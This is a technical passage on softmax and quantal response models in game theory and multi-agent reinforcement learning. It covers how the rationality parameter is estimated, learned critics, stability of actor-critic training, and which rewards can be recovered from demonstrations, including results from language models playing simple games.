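$$\lambda_{\text{row}} = \frac{\log(0.527/0.473)}{1.3926 \times 0.366 - 0.2785} = \frac{0.108}{0.231} = 0.47,$$

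$$\lambda_{\text{column}} = \frac{\log(0.366/0.634)}{1.1141\,(1 - 2 \times 0.527)} = \frac{-0.549}{-0.060} = 9.1.$$

This calculation takes the opponents' observed frequencies as given, an approach that Turocy traces to Bajari and Hortaçsu. Fitting one shared $\lambda$ this way gives 1.01, while the joint equilibrium fit gives 1.85. Even the shared estimate therefore depends on whether the model requires the two policies to be consistent.

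The column players' estimate is unstable because it divides by a small number. Gambit's replication uses 128 choices per role, so the frequency of Top has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. If the row players had chosen Top one standard error more often, or about six more times, the two estimates would have been 1.24 and 3.5. With one standard error fewer, both would have been negative.

We can use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether noise alone could explain the gap. The log-likelihood is −174.76 with a shared $\lambda$ and −172.61 with a separate $\lambda$ for each player. Twice the difference is 4.3. If the players shared one $\lambda$, noise would produce a value at least this large about 4% of the time.

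However, the figure of 128 choices may be too low. According to Gambit, the log-likelihoods printed in McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper are exactly ten times larger than its own, as they would be with ten times as many choices. Frequencies of 52.7% and 36.6%, rounded to one decimal place, are also possible with 1,280 choices but not with 128. With 1,280 independent choices per role, the test statistic would be 43, and noise would be a very poor explanation. The 95% intervals would put $\lambda$ below about 1 for the row players and above about 4 for the column players. But repeated choices by the same people are unlikely to be independent, so this calculation probably overstates the evidence.

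Using one $\lambda$ for both roles assumes that an extra unit of payoff changes the log odds by the same amount in each. Estimating a separate $\lambda$ for each role still assumes that everyone in that role is equally sensitive to payoffs. *Homogeneity Bias* points out that most experiments estimate a single $\lambda$ for a pool of subjects, although we should expect sensitivity to vary within a large population.

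Pooling choices from players with different values of $\lambda$ can also make $\lambda$ appear to depend on the game. Suppose that half the players have $\lambda = 0.5$ and half have $\lambda = 5$. When one action is better by 0.2, the pool chooses it 63% of the time, which implies $\lambda = 2.6$. When it is better by 1, the pool chooses it 81% of the time, which implies $\lambda = 1.4$. The estimate falls even though no player's $\lambda$ has changed, because the more sensitive players choose the better action almost every time at the larger gap, and widening it further would have little effect on them.

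In *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested the logit model's prediction that behaviour changes with the size of the payoffs and found little experimental support for it. A version of the model that let players differ fitted significantly better.

### How lambda varies with the game

If $\lambda$ were a fixed trait of a person, one value should work across many games. In *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024) tested this on 93,460 choices in 2,416 games with two actions per player. Each participant played 20 different games without feedback. The researchers scored each model's accuracy on a scale from 0% for random choice to 100% for a neural network that predicts choices directly from the payoffs.

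Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A softmax model with one fixed $\lambda$, in which players dislike risk and expect their opponents to choose at random, scored 82%. The score rose to 96% when players reasoned one step further and a neural network set both the players' own $\lambda$ and the $\lambda$ they attributed to their opponents separately for each game. Variation in the players' own $\lambda$ mattered more than variation in what they believed about their opponents.

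Zhu and colleagues' network had to predict $\lambda$ from the payoffs in games it had not seen. Because $\lambda$ could not be set freely to fit each game, the network's good fit means it must have found regularities that carry over to new games. Games with a lower predicted $\lambda$ tended to require more steps of reasoning or harder trade-offs.

The researchers combined such features into a complexity index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 participants. People took longer and were less sure of their choices in games with a higher index, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24. These results suggest that $\lambda$ partly measures how hard the game is. It may also reflect errors in the model's assumptions about beliefs and attitudes to risk.

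Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes a similar change for decisions over time, replacing the constant $\lambda$ with a function of the state. The model can then describe a driver who is careful at a crossing and careless on an empty road. But the change also makes the scale ambiguity worse when rewards are unknown. If an agent in some state chooses one of two actions 73% of the time, $\lambda$ could be 1 and that action's payoff higher by 1, or $\lambda$ could be 0.1 and the payoff higher by 10. A constant $\lambda$ leaves the same ambiguity, but the relative sizes of the payoff gaps can still be inferred by comparing behaviour across states.

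### Errors that repeat

All these models treat errors as random and independent from one decision to the next. In *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the field, Bergerson (2021) objects that people also make systematic errors, which can distort the inferred rewards. In one example, a soccer player gives too much weight to nearby options and shoots when a long pass would be better. An observer who expects only random errors might conclude that the player values shooting more than winning.

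In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) focus on errors that persist over time. In their example, a person can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If an observer already knows the rewards, a softmax model still predicts B for the fifth day, because its prediction depends only on the current state, not on past choices.

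Their alternative is to apply the exponential to whole policies. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a policy $\pi$, the probability density of a person having that policy is

$$p(\pi) \propto \exp(\lambda J(\pi)).$$

The person keeps the same policy, so each observed action is evidence about later ones. As a simplified example, suppose the softmax gives A a probability of 0.1 every day. Four days of A then have a probability of 0.0001, and the prediction for the fifth day is still 0.1. Suppose instead that each person has a fixed probability of taking A, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 0.9. The average is still 0.1, but most people almost always or almost never take A. Four days of A then have a probability of 0.03, and the prediction for the fifth day rises to 0.82.

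Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. The model predicted human actions far better than the softmax model and about as well as behaviour cloning, which needed much more human data. It adapted to a player within a single episode of less than three minutes.

The model is a limited answer to the objection because it assumes that people are usually close to optimal, and it may do badly when they are not. The tests also used known rewards, and Laidlaw and Dragan only hope that the model will improve reward inference. Even if it does, the scale ambiguity would remain, because $\lambda$ and the return still appear only as a product.

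The fixed-point condition can hold even when players have persistent habits. If players meet a new random opponent each time they play a one-shot game, each faces the population's average behaviour. A population in which 40% of drivers always go then presents the same risk as one in which every driver goes 40% of the time. The difference matters when the same players meet repeatedly and can learn each other's habits. Averaging doesn't remove errors that most of the population shares.

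### Fits to language models

The problem of shared errors is easy to see in language models, because a researcher can ask one model the same question many times. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, had six models play a version of matching pennies. The row player wins $k$ times a base prize for matching on Top, and all other prizes are one or two times the base prize. At $k = 8$, models that reasoned before answering chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of replies, close to the 96% that Goeree and Holt found in people. In this game, the fixed-point condition with one shared $\lambda$ never gives Top a probability above about 85%, so it fits neither the models' choices nor people's.

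One of the models, GPT-6 Luna, chose Left in 23.1% of its replies as the column player at $k = 8$. If it expects opponents to play as it does, its choices imply a $\lambda$ of at least 3.5 per base prize as the row player but at most 1.34 as the column player. The same model can therefore have a different $\lambda$ in each role of the same game.

Foster also raised the base prize from \$10 to \$100 and \$1,000. With a fixed $\lambda$ per dollar and a fixed belief about the opponent, each tenfold increase should multiply the log odds by ten. A tenfold increase moved no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points. The prizes were hypothetical, so the models may have responded only to their relative sizes.

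The averages also hide a pattern in the choices. At $k = 2$, the two actions are equally good against an opponent who randomizes evenly, so the logit model predicts 50% at every $\lambda$. Gemma 4's replies as the row player matched this prediction on average, but with reasoning it chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies. The average was 50% only because Foster listed each action first equally often.

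The $\lambda$ estimated for a language model reflects its sampling temperature as well as its response to payoffs. The sampling temperature controls how random the model's output is, and the experimenter can often set it. If the model answers with one of two letters, doubling the temperature halves the log odds between them, and so halves the estimated $\lambda$ for a fixed opponent.

*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) holds the opponent's behaviour fixed to estimate $\lambda$ for language models and a human panel, and tests quantal response equilibrium separately. For one model, GPT-OSS, the equilibrium equations had more than one solution in six games.

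In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier estimates from 1,855 interactions among seven language models. In one of their games, players claim to hold a number at least as high as their real one and decide when to challenge the other's claim. The language models bluffed at rates between 11% and 73%. A constant bluffing rate fitted to each language model predicted new choices at least as well as every equilibrium model they tried, including quantal response equilibrium. Rewording the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, but left Claude Haiku's near 59%. Their estimates of $\lambda$ also used a formula for expected payoffs that didn't match the game. They now treat $\lambda$ as a summary that depends on the payoffs and the model, and they don't compare it with human estimates.

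## Putting a learned critic in place of the true return

Agent $i$'s true return depends on its rewards, the transition probabilities and everyone's policies. An observer who has only recordings lacks the rewards, and in a large game could not compute the return exactly even with them. Haynam and colleagues therefore use a critic $\hat{Q}_i(s,a)$, which estimates the return and whose values a learner can adjust to fit data. They call a policy a generalized Boltzmann policy with respect to the critic if it satisfies

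$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,\hat{Q}_i(s,a_i,a_{-i})\right)}{\sum_{b_i} \exp\left(\lambda \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,\hat{Q}_i(s,b_i,a_{-i})\right)}.$$

This is the fixed-point condition with $\hat{Q}_i$ in place of $Q_i^{\pi}$.

### Every policy fits some critic

The definition alone rules out almost nothing. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let the critic be

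$$\hat{Q}_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) + c(s),$$

where $c(s)$ is any number that depends only on the state. This critic ignores the other agents' actions, so averaging over them changes nothing, and its softmax is the policy we started with. For example, a driver who goes 95% of the time at $\lambda = 1$ fits a critic with a value of −0.05 for going and −3.00 for waiting, whatever a crash costs.

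The condition restricts the policies only when a Bellman equation ties the critic to rewards. At the one-shot crossing, that equation requires the critic to equal the payoffs, which are 0 for waiting, 2 for going when the other driver waits, and −4 for going when both go. If both drivers go 95% of the time, going has an expected payoff of −3.7, and the softmax response is to go only 2.4% of the time, so the Bellman equation rules out this pair of policies.

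For one agent acting over time, the soft Bellman equations determine a single policy, but only if the rewards are given. An observer who can choose the rewards freely can take any critic and rearrange the Bellman equation to find rewards for which that critic is a solution.

### Joint and marginal critics

The definition uses a joint critic, which scores the actions of all agents together. With four cars and three actions each, the critic has 81 values per state for each car.

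Once we fix the joint critics, each state becomes a separate one-shot game whose payoffs are the critics' values. We still have to solve for the policies together, and there may be several solutions. At the crossing, the same payoffs support three solutions at $\lambda = 1$. A learner could train policies alongside the joint critics and penalize violations of the condition. Haynam and colleagues mention this option but choose a simpler one, a marginal critic for each agent:

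$$\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,\hat{Q}_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

A marginal critic has one value for each of the agent's own actions, so each car needs three values per state instead of 81. The policy follows directly:

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\lambda \bar{Q}_i(s,a_i)\right)}{\sum_{b_i}\exp\left(\lambda \bar{Q}_i(s,b_i)\right)}.$$

The learner doesn't need a separate model of the policy. Nachum and colleagues use the same shortcut for one agent, computing both the policy and the state value from a single model of action values.

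Marginal critics build the dependence on the other agents into their values. In the crossing's symmetric solution, going has a marginal value of −0.40 for both drivers. In one of the other two solutions, its marginal value is −3.11 for the first driver and 1.74 for the second. A pair of marginal critics is therefore specific to one solution, while the joint critics are the same in all three.

However, a marginal critic goes out of date as soon as the other agents change their behaviour. Suppose the second driver becomes cautious and goes only 10% of the time. Going is now worth 1.4 to the first driver, whose softmax response is to go 80% of the time. But the old marginal critic still gives going a value of −0.40, so a driver using it still goes 40% of the time. With a joint critic, the first driver only has to recompute the average over the second driver's actions.

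*Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent's score can depend on its partner. Agents trained to play Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, averaged 24.04 with their training partners. When agents from separate training runs played together, the median score was 0.12. Each agent had learned to rely on conventions that its new partner didn't share.

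In games with more than one step, joint critics go out of date too, because a return depends on what everyone does later. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse learners whose joint critics have to track changing policies. They prove that the estimates keep up if the policies change slowly enough and the learners keep exploring.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares critics that have information about the whole system with critics that don't, and finds that centralizing the critic is not strictly beneficial. One possible drawback is noise. If a driver at the crossing estimates the value of going by looking up the other driver's latest action in a joint critic, the estimate is 2 about 60% of the time and −4 about 40% of the time. The estimates average to the correct −0.40, but their standard deviation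 is 2.9. A marginal critic gives −0.40 directly.

### The one-agent problem behind a marginal critic

Suppose that everyone except agent $i$ keeps to a fixed policy. The soft return of a joint action is the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of the next state. If we average this over the others' actions, the soft value of each possible next state stays the same, so only the rewards and transition probabilities need averaging:

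$$\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = \bar{r}_i(s,a_i) + \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s'),$$

$$\bar{r}_i(s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,r_i(s,a_i,a_{-i}), \qquad \bar{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a_i,a_{-i}).$$

To find $V_i$, let $w$ be the weight on entropy, so that

$$V_i(s) = \sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) + w\,H(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)).$$

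The policy is a softmax, so $\log \pi_i(a_i \mid s) = \lambda\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \log Z_i(s)$, where $Z_i(s) = \sum_{b_i}\exp(\lambda\bar{Q}_i(s,b_i))$. Multiplying by $-\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ and summing over actions gives the entropy, $\log Z_i(s) - \lambda\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i)$. Substituting this into the formula for $V_i$ gives

$$V_i(s) = (1-w\lambda)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) + w\log Z_i(s).$$

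With $w = 1/\lambda$, the first term vanishes, leaving the soft maximum, $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log Z_i(s)$. The equations for $\bar{Q}_i$ and $V_i$ are then the soft Bellman equations for a single agent, with averaged rewards and transitions. Haynam and colleagues call the result a marginalized soft Bellman condition. The single-agent proof shows that it has exactly one solution for each choice of the other agents' policies. The marginal critics solve the whole game only if each one solves the problem that the other agents' softmax policies create.

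### The weight on entropy

Haynam and colleagues set $w = 1$ but keep a general $\lambda$ in the softmax, which gives

$$V_i(s) = (1-\lambda)\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i \mid s)\,\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) + \log Z_i(s).$$

They also call the entropy term a penalty, although its sign makes it a bonus. They equate the marginal critic with the optimal soft return of the one-agent problem, which is correct only at $\lambda = 1$.

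At high $\lambda$, the mismatch between the softmax and the entropy weight can make a state's value fall when one of its actions improves. Suppose $\lambda = 5$ and an agent has two actions, worth 0.2 and 0. The formula gives the state a value of 0.728. If the better action improves to 0.3, the state's value falls to 0.720. The agent picks the better action more often, so the average value of its choice rises, but its entropy falls. With an entropy weight of 1, the loss outweighs the gain. With the correct weight of 0.2, the state's value rises from 0.263 to 0.340. For two actions, the wrong weight can cause such a fall whenever $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.6. The single-agent proof of a unique solution also no longer applies, because it requires a soft maximum.

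### How critic errors change one agent's policy

Suppose that a marginal critic's value for every action is within $e$ of the correct value. In the softmax, the numerator is then wrong by a factor of at most $\exp(\lambda e)$. The same is true of the denominator, because it is a sum of such terms. In the worst case one is too high and the other too low, so

$$\exp(-2\lambda e) \le \frac{\hat{\pi}_i(a_i \mid s)}{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)} \le \exp(2\lambda e),$$

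where $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the policy from the inaccurate critic. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) proves the same bound in logarithms. At $\lambda = 5$, an error of 0.1 allows a factor of $e^1 \approx 2.7$, where this $e$ is the base of the natural logarithm.

Rare actions come closest to this limit. With two actions, errors of 0.1 in opposite directions can raise a probability of 1% to 2.7%, but a probability of 50% only to 73%. An error that is the same for every action does not change the policy.

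A learner can't measure $e$ without the correct values, but if it has the rewards and transitions, it can check how closely the critic satisfies the soft Bellman equation. If the other agents' policies are fixed and the two sides of the equation differ by at most $d$ in any state, the critic's error is at most $d$ plus the discounted error at the next step. So $e \le d + \gamma e$, which gives $e \le d/(1-\gamma)$. For example, when $\gamma = 0.9$ and $d = 0.01$, the error can be as large as 0.1.

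Errors can also build up during training. In soft policy iteration, a learner estimates the soft return of its current policy, replaces the policy with the softmax of the estimate, and repeats. For one agent with $\gamma = 0.9$, *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* proves that if the estimates are within 0.01 of the true values in every round, the soft return eventually comes within 1.8 of the optimum. This worst-case bound is 180 times the error in a single round.

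### Why the joint solution can be further off

The factor $\exp(2\lambda e)$ applies to one agent's response when the others' policies stay fixed. In a game, one agent's mistake changes the correct values for the others, and their responses can amplify that mistake.

In the coordination game, two players each receive 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Suppose both players' joint critics overestimate the payoff from A by 0.01, whatever the other player does. Without this error, both players choosing A half the time is a solution. The table shows how far the error moves a player's probability of choosing A from 50%, first if the other player stays at 50% and then if both respond to each other.

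| $\lambda$ | A, other player fixed | A, both respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 50.5% |
| 1.9 | 50.5% | 58.1% |
| 2 | 50.5% | 65.2% |

If one player chooses A slightly more often, the other's response is a shift $\lambda/2$ times as large, which prompts a further shift by the first player, and so on. The total is the direct effect of the error multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{2} + \left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\lambda/2}.$$

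At $\lambda = 1.9$ this factor is 20. The actual shift is slightly smaller than the factor implies because the softmax flattens away from 50%, but it still far exceeds the one-agent bound, which would allow at most 51.9%.

At $\lambda = 2$, where the solution splits into three, the sum is infinite. The shift stays finite but is roughly proportional to the cube root of the error, so making the critics a thousand times more accurate reduces it only about tenfold. Above the splitting point, an error can remove a solution. At $\lambda = 3$ with accurate critics, there is a solution in which each player chooses A only 7% of the time. If both critics overestimate A by 0.14, the only remaining solution has each player choosing A 96% of the time.

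If the response map of a one-shot game is a contraction, multiplying the distance between any two joint policies by at most $\kappa < 1$, then the solution shifts by at most $1/(1-\kappa)$ times the largest direct effect on any agent. Interaction can also reduce errors. If both drivers' critics at the crossing overestimate the value of going by the same small amount, each driver's increased probability of going makes the other less likely to go, so the symmetric solution moves less than either driver's policy would if the other's policy stayed fixed.

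Marginal critics also have this problem. The bound of $\exp(2\lambda e)$ holds for every agent if the critics' values are within $e$ of those at the exact solution. But a learner usually trains each marginal critic against the other agents' current policies. When those policies differ from the exact solution, the critic can be perfectly accurate for them and still be far from its value at that solution.

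### Actor-critic training

Softmax policies also arise when agents learn from their own rewards with actor-critic methods, which train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which each agent updates its critic from its own actions, its rewards and the states that follow. The agent never models the others' actions, but those actions affect its rewards and the next states, so it learns a marginal critic, whose values are averaged over them.

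For any two actions $a$ and $b$, let $z$ be the log odds $\log(\pi_i(a \mid s)/\pi_i(b \mid s))$. At each step the actor changes $z$ by

$$\alpha\left[\bar{Q}_i(s,a) - \bar{Q}_i(s,b) - \eta z\right],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\eta$ is the weight on entropy. The difference in values pushes the policy towards the better action, while the last term pulls it back towards equal probabilities. The two balance when $z = (\bar{Q}_i(s,a)-\bar{Q}_i(s,b))/\eta$, which is a softmax with $\lambda = 1/\eta$. Muglich and colleagues reach the same conclusion by holding a converged critic fixed and maximizing expected value plus weighted entropy.

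In both papers, the critic estimates ordinary returns, without an entropy bonus for later choices. So if the actor and critic both converge, the policies satisfy the plain version of the fixed-point condition. The marginal critics of Haynam and colleagues use soft values instead.

The balance also has to be stable, or small deviations will push the policies away from it. Geng and colleagues assume that the critic learns much faster than the actor. They use a matrix to describe how small changes in the players' log odds affect the differences between action values, and prove that a solution is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix has a real part below $\eta$. In the coordination game, the eigenvalues at the 50% solution are 0.5 and −0.5, so it is stable when $\eta > 0.5$, or $\lambda < 2$. The solution also splits at $\lambda = 2$. In matching pennies with unequal stakes, the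 eigenvalues are purely imaginary, so the solution is stable at every finite $\lambda$. If the players instead jump straight to their softmax responses, they spiral away from it once $\lambda$ exceeds about 2.5.

Geng and colleagues also simulated a two-state version of matching pennies in which the players swap roles whenever the first player chooses heads. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and no entropy term, the policies moved chaotically. With $\eta = 0.1$ ($\lambda = 10$), all ten starting points they tried led to the solution where both players choose heads half the time.

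D'Andrea and Light argue that agents that learn independently should not be expected to converge to fixed equilibrium policies in every Markov game, since computing such policies is hard even for two players who take turns. They prove a weaker result for two common types of learning algorithm. Over a long run of training, no player could have gained on average by always switching to one particular action in a given state, if everyone then followed the policies in use at the time. This result doesn't require convergence, so it can hold even when no fixed critic describes the agents' behaviour.

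## What demonstrations can reveal about rewards

Demonstrations leave much about the rewards undetermined, even if the agents satisfy the fixed-point condition exactly and an observer has unlimited recordings of them and knows $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. The observer can work out every agent's policy in each state the agents visit. Softmax choice gives every joint action a positive probability, so the observer can also work out the transition probabilities in those states. Knowing $\lambda$ matters because the agents' choices depend on $\lambda$ and the rewards only through their product.

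### From log odds to rewards

When we compare two actions of the same agent, the softmax denominator cancels:

$$\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) - \bar{Q}_i(s,b_i) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i \mid s)}{\pi_i(b_i \mid s)}.$$

With $m$ actions, the policy gives $m-1$ such differences in each state, but not the overall level of the returns. In the soft version of the condition, that level is the soft value $V_i(s)$, so $\bar{Q}_i(s,a_i) = V_i(s) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$. Substituting this into the Bellman equation and rearranging gives

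$$\bar{r}_i(s,a_i) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\log\pi_i(a_i \mid s) + V_i(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,V_i(s').$$

As before, a bar means an average over the other agents' actions. The observer knows the policy and the averaged transitions $\bar{P}_i$, but the recordings don't restrict $V_i$. For any choice of $V_i(s)$ in each state, the formula gives averaged rewards that explain the observed policy exactly. The plain version adds $H(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s))/\lambda$ to the right-hand side, because its values leave out the entropy bonus.

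### What stays hidden

A softmax depends only on differences in value, so adding a number $c(s)$ to all of an agent's returns in state $s$ doesn't change its policy. In a one-shot game, for example, a driver with payoffs of 0, 2 and −4 behaves the same as one with payoffs of 10, 12 and 6.

**Potential-based shaping.** When the game continues, the rewards have to change in a particular way for every return in state $s$ to rise by $c(s)$. According to the formula above, each averaged reward must rise by

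$$c(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}\bar{P}_i(s' \mid s,a_i)\,c(s').$$

Suppose a lone driver at a crossing has $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The driver can wait, which gives no reward and leads to the same choice again, or go, which gives a reward of 2 and ends the task. Let $c$ be 1 at the crossing and 0 afterwards. Shaping the rewards with $c$ changes the reward for waiting to $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ and the reward for going to $2 + 1 = 3$. The driver goes 28% of the time at each step with either set of rewards. But if the rules change so that waiting ends the task half the time, the driver goes 72% of the time with the original rewards and 81% with the shaped rewards.

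In a game, we can shape the reward for each joint action by using $P(s' \mid s,a)$ instead of the average. Agent $i$'s returns then rise by $c(s)$ whatever the others do, so we could not tell the shaped reward from the original even if the others changed their policies.

**Dependence on the others' actions.** The formula gives only averaged rewards. Suppose we add an amount $\Delta(a_i,a_{-i})$ to agent $i$'s reward for each joint action in some state, chosen so that

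$$\sum_{a_{-i}}\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\,\Delta(a_i,a_{-i}) = 0 \quad \text{for every } a_i.$$

Many changes to an agent's rewards leave its averaged rewards, and therefore its policy, unchanged. At the four-car intersection, each car has 81 rewards per state, one for each joint action, but its policy gives only two differences between averaged rewards.

Three players each choose heads or tails against an opponent. The first receives 1 for matching the opponent, the second receives 0.5 whatever happens, and the third receives 1 for not matching. Against an opponent who mixes 50–50, heads and tails are each worth 0.5 to all three players. The table shows how often each player chooses heads at $\lambda = 5$.

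| Player's payoff | Opponent mixes 50–50 | Opponent always plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for matching | 0.5 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 always | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 for not matching | 0.5 | 0.007 |

The observer may not even be able to tell what kind of game the agents are playing. If two players each choose between two actions with equal probability, they could be playing a coordination game, matching pennies or a game in which their actions don't affect their rewards, because these policies satisfy the fixed-point condition in all three. Bergerault and colleagues cite a general result by Freihaut and Ramponi that the rewards consistent with observed play sometimes don't reveal whether a game is cooperative or competitive.

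### Zero-sum games with known features

An observer can narrow down the possible rewards by assuming more about them. Liao and colleagues use the same model as Virk and colleagues, a zero-sum game whose payoffs combine known features $\phi$ with $d$ unknown weights $\theta$, but they treat $\lambda$ as known. If the players have $m$ and $n$ actions, their log odds give $m+n-2$ linear equations for the weights. The weights are unique exactly when the matrix of coefficients has rank $d$, which requires $d \le m+n-2$. Without the features, a game with six actions per player has 36 unknown payoffs and only ten equations.

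If the rank condition fails, Liao and colleagues report a set of weights instead of a single estimate. Writing the estimated equations as $\hat{X}\theta = \hat{y}$, they keep every $\theta$ that satisfies

$$\|\hat{X}\theta - \hat{y}\|^2 \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad \|\theta\|^2 \le M.$$

The tolerance $\kappa$ allows for sampling error and shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ observations, while $M$ limits the size of the weights. With a suitable $\kappa$, the set provably contains, with high probability, all the weights within that limit that fit the true policies. The distance between the set and those weights shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. More data removes the sampling error but does not determine which of the weights that fit are the true ones.

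In simulations with two features, the estimated weights approached the true ones at about this rate as the number of observations rose from a thousand to a million. In a second set of simulations, with six features, the rank condition failed. The estimated weights did not converge to the true ones, but the policies they implied still converged to the true policies.

For Markov games with a fixed number of steps, the method solves these equations for the returns at each step, then recovers the rewards from the Bellman equation using estimated transition probabilities. Liao and colleagues state that the reward at a step is unique exactly when the rank condition holds at that step and all later ones. However, the rank condition can't hold under their other assumption that the transition probabilities are linear in the same features, so $P(s' \mid s,a,b) = \phi(s,a,b)^{\top}w(s')$ for some vectors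 $w(s')$. The probabilities sum to one, so the vector $v = \sum_{s'}w(s')$ satisfies $\phi(s,a,b)^{\top}v = 1$ for every state and pair of actions. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the weights shifts all returns at that step by the same amount, which leaves the policies unchanged. The rewards are therefore unique at best up to an additive constant for each step. The confidence sets can still describe this ambiguity.

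The method was tested on a simulated game with four states, five actions per player and six steps. With ten times as much data, the error in the predicted policies fell by 66%, close to the 68% that a $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate implies. The error in the rewards fell by only 41%, as one might expect if part of the rewards cannot be determined.

### When the ambiguity matters

Rewards that fit the demonstrations can still be useless for planning. Bergerault and colleagues study Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. They evaluate an inferred reward by how much the leader loses by planning with it instead of with the follower's true reward.

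Suppose the leader earns 1 whenever the follower chooses heads, and has seen the follower respond only to 50–50 mixing. At $\lambda = 5$, a follower who likes to match chooses heads 99.3% of the time if the leader commits to heads. A follower who likes to mismatch chooses heads equally often if the leader commits to tails. The leader can't tell from the demonstrations which follower it faces. For any leader policy, the two followers' probabilities of choosing heads add up to one, so against at least one of them the leader earns at most 0.5, which is at least 0.493 less than the best policy against that follower would earn.

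Bergerault and colleagues prove that this problem can arise with any leader policy, not just an even mix. For each policy, they construct two followers who respond to it identically but require opposite policies from the leader. A learning method that observes responses only to that policy cannot guarantee a loss below a certain fixed amount with probability above one half, even with infinitely many observations.

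### Learning from several policies

Responses to different policies can resolve this ambiguity. Suppose a driver with $\lambda = 1$ goes 62.2% of the time when the other driver goes 25% of the time, and 26.9% of the time when the other goes half the time. The log odds are 0.5 and −1. If going is worth $A$ more than waiting when the other driver waits, and $B$ more when the other goes, then

$$0.75A + 0.25B = 0.5, \qquad 0.5A + 0.5B = -1.$$

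The solution is $A = 2$ and $B = -4$, the payoffs at the crossing. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) show in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that this works in any one-round game with a leader and a softmax follower. If the leader has $m$ actions, the follower's exact responses to $m$ linearly independent leader policies are enough, however many actions the follower has.

Demonstrations don't reveal one number for each leader action, because the follower's choice depends only on the differences in reward between its own actions. The missing number doesn't affect predictions of the follower's behaviour or the leader's best policy, but it does affect how well off the follower is. For example, if a driver's reward is 3 lower whenever the other driver goes, whatever the first driver does, the first driver's choices don't change. A planner maximizing the two drivers' total reward would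 need to know about that loss.

Wu and colleagues also show that noisy followers can be easier to learn from than exact ones. In their example, one of the follower's actions is always worth 0.9 and the other is always worth 1. An exact follower never chooses the worse action, so its behaviour doesn't show how much worse that action is. At $\lambda = 8$, a softmax follower chooses it 31% of the time, which reveals the gap of 0.1. For exact followers, earlier methods may need a number of observations that grows exponentially with the size of the game. For softmax followers, Wu and colleagues prove that about

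$$\frac{m\log(mn/\delta)}{\rho\,\epsilon^2}$$

observations are enough, up to a constant factor. Here $n$ is the number of follower actions, $\rho$ is the lowest probability of any follower action during learning, $\epsilon/\lambda$ is the allowed error in the payoffs, and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure.

Too much noise also makes learning slower. If $p$ is the probability of choosing the better of two actions, the standard error of the estimated payoff gap after $N$ choices is approximately $1/(\lambda\sqrt{Np(1-p)})$. The table uses this formula to show how many choices are needed to estimate a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.02.

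| $\lambda$ | Probability of the worse action | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.378 | 43,000 |
| 2.4 | 0.083 | 5,700 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 550,000 |

At low $\lambda$ the gap has little effect on choices, and at high $\lambda$ the worse action hardly ever appears. Simulations by Wu and colleagues with ten actions per player showed the same pattern. In their basic method, the leader plays each of its actions in turn. If the follower almost always responds to an action in the same way, a second version mixes that action with a random policy to make the follower's choice less predictable. This improved accuracy with more rational followers, but accuracy still declined as $\lambda$ rose further.

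### Choosing informative policies

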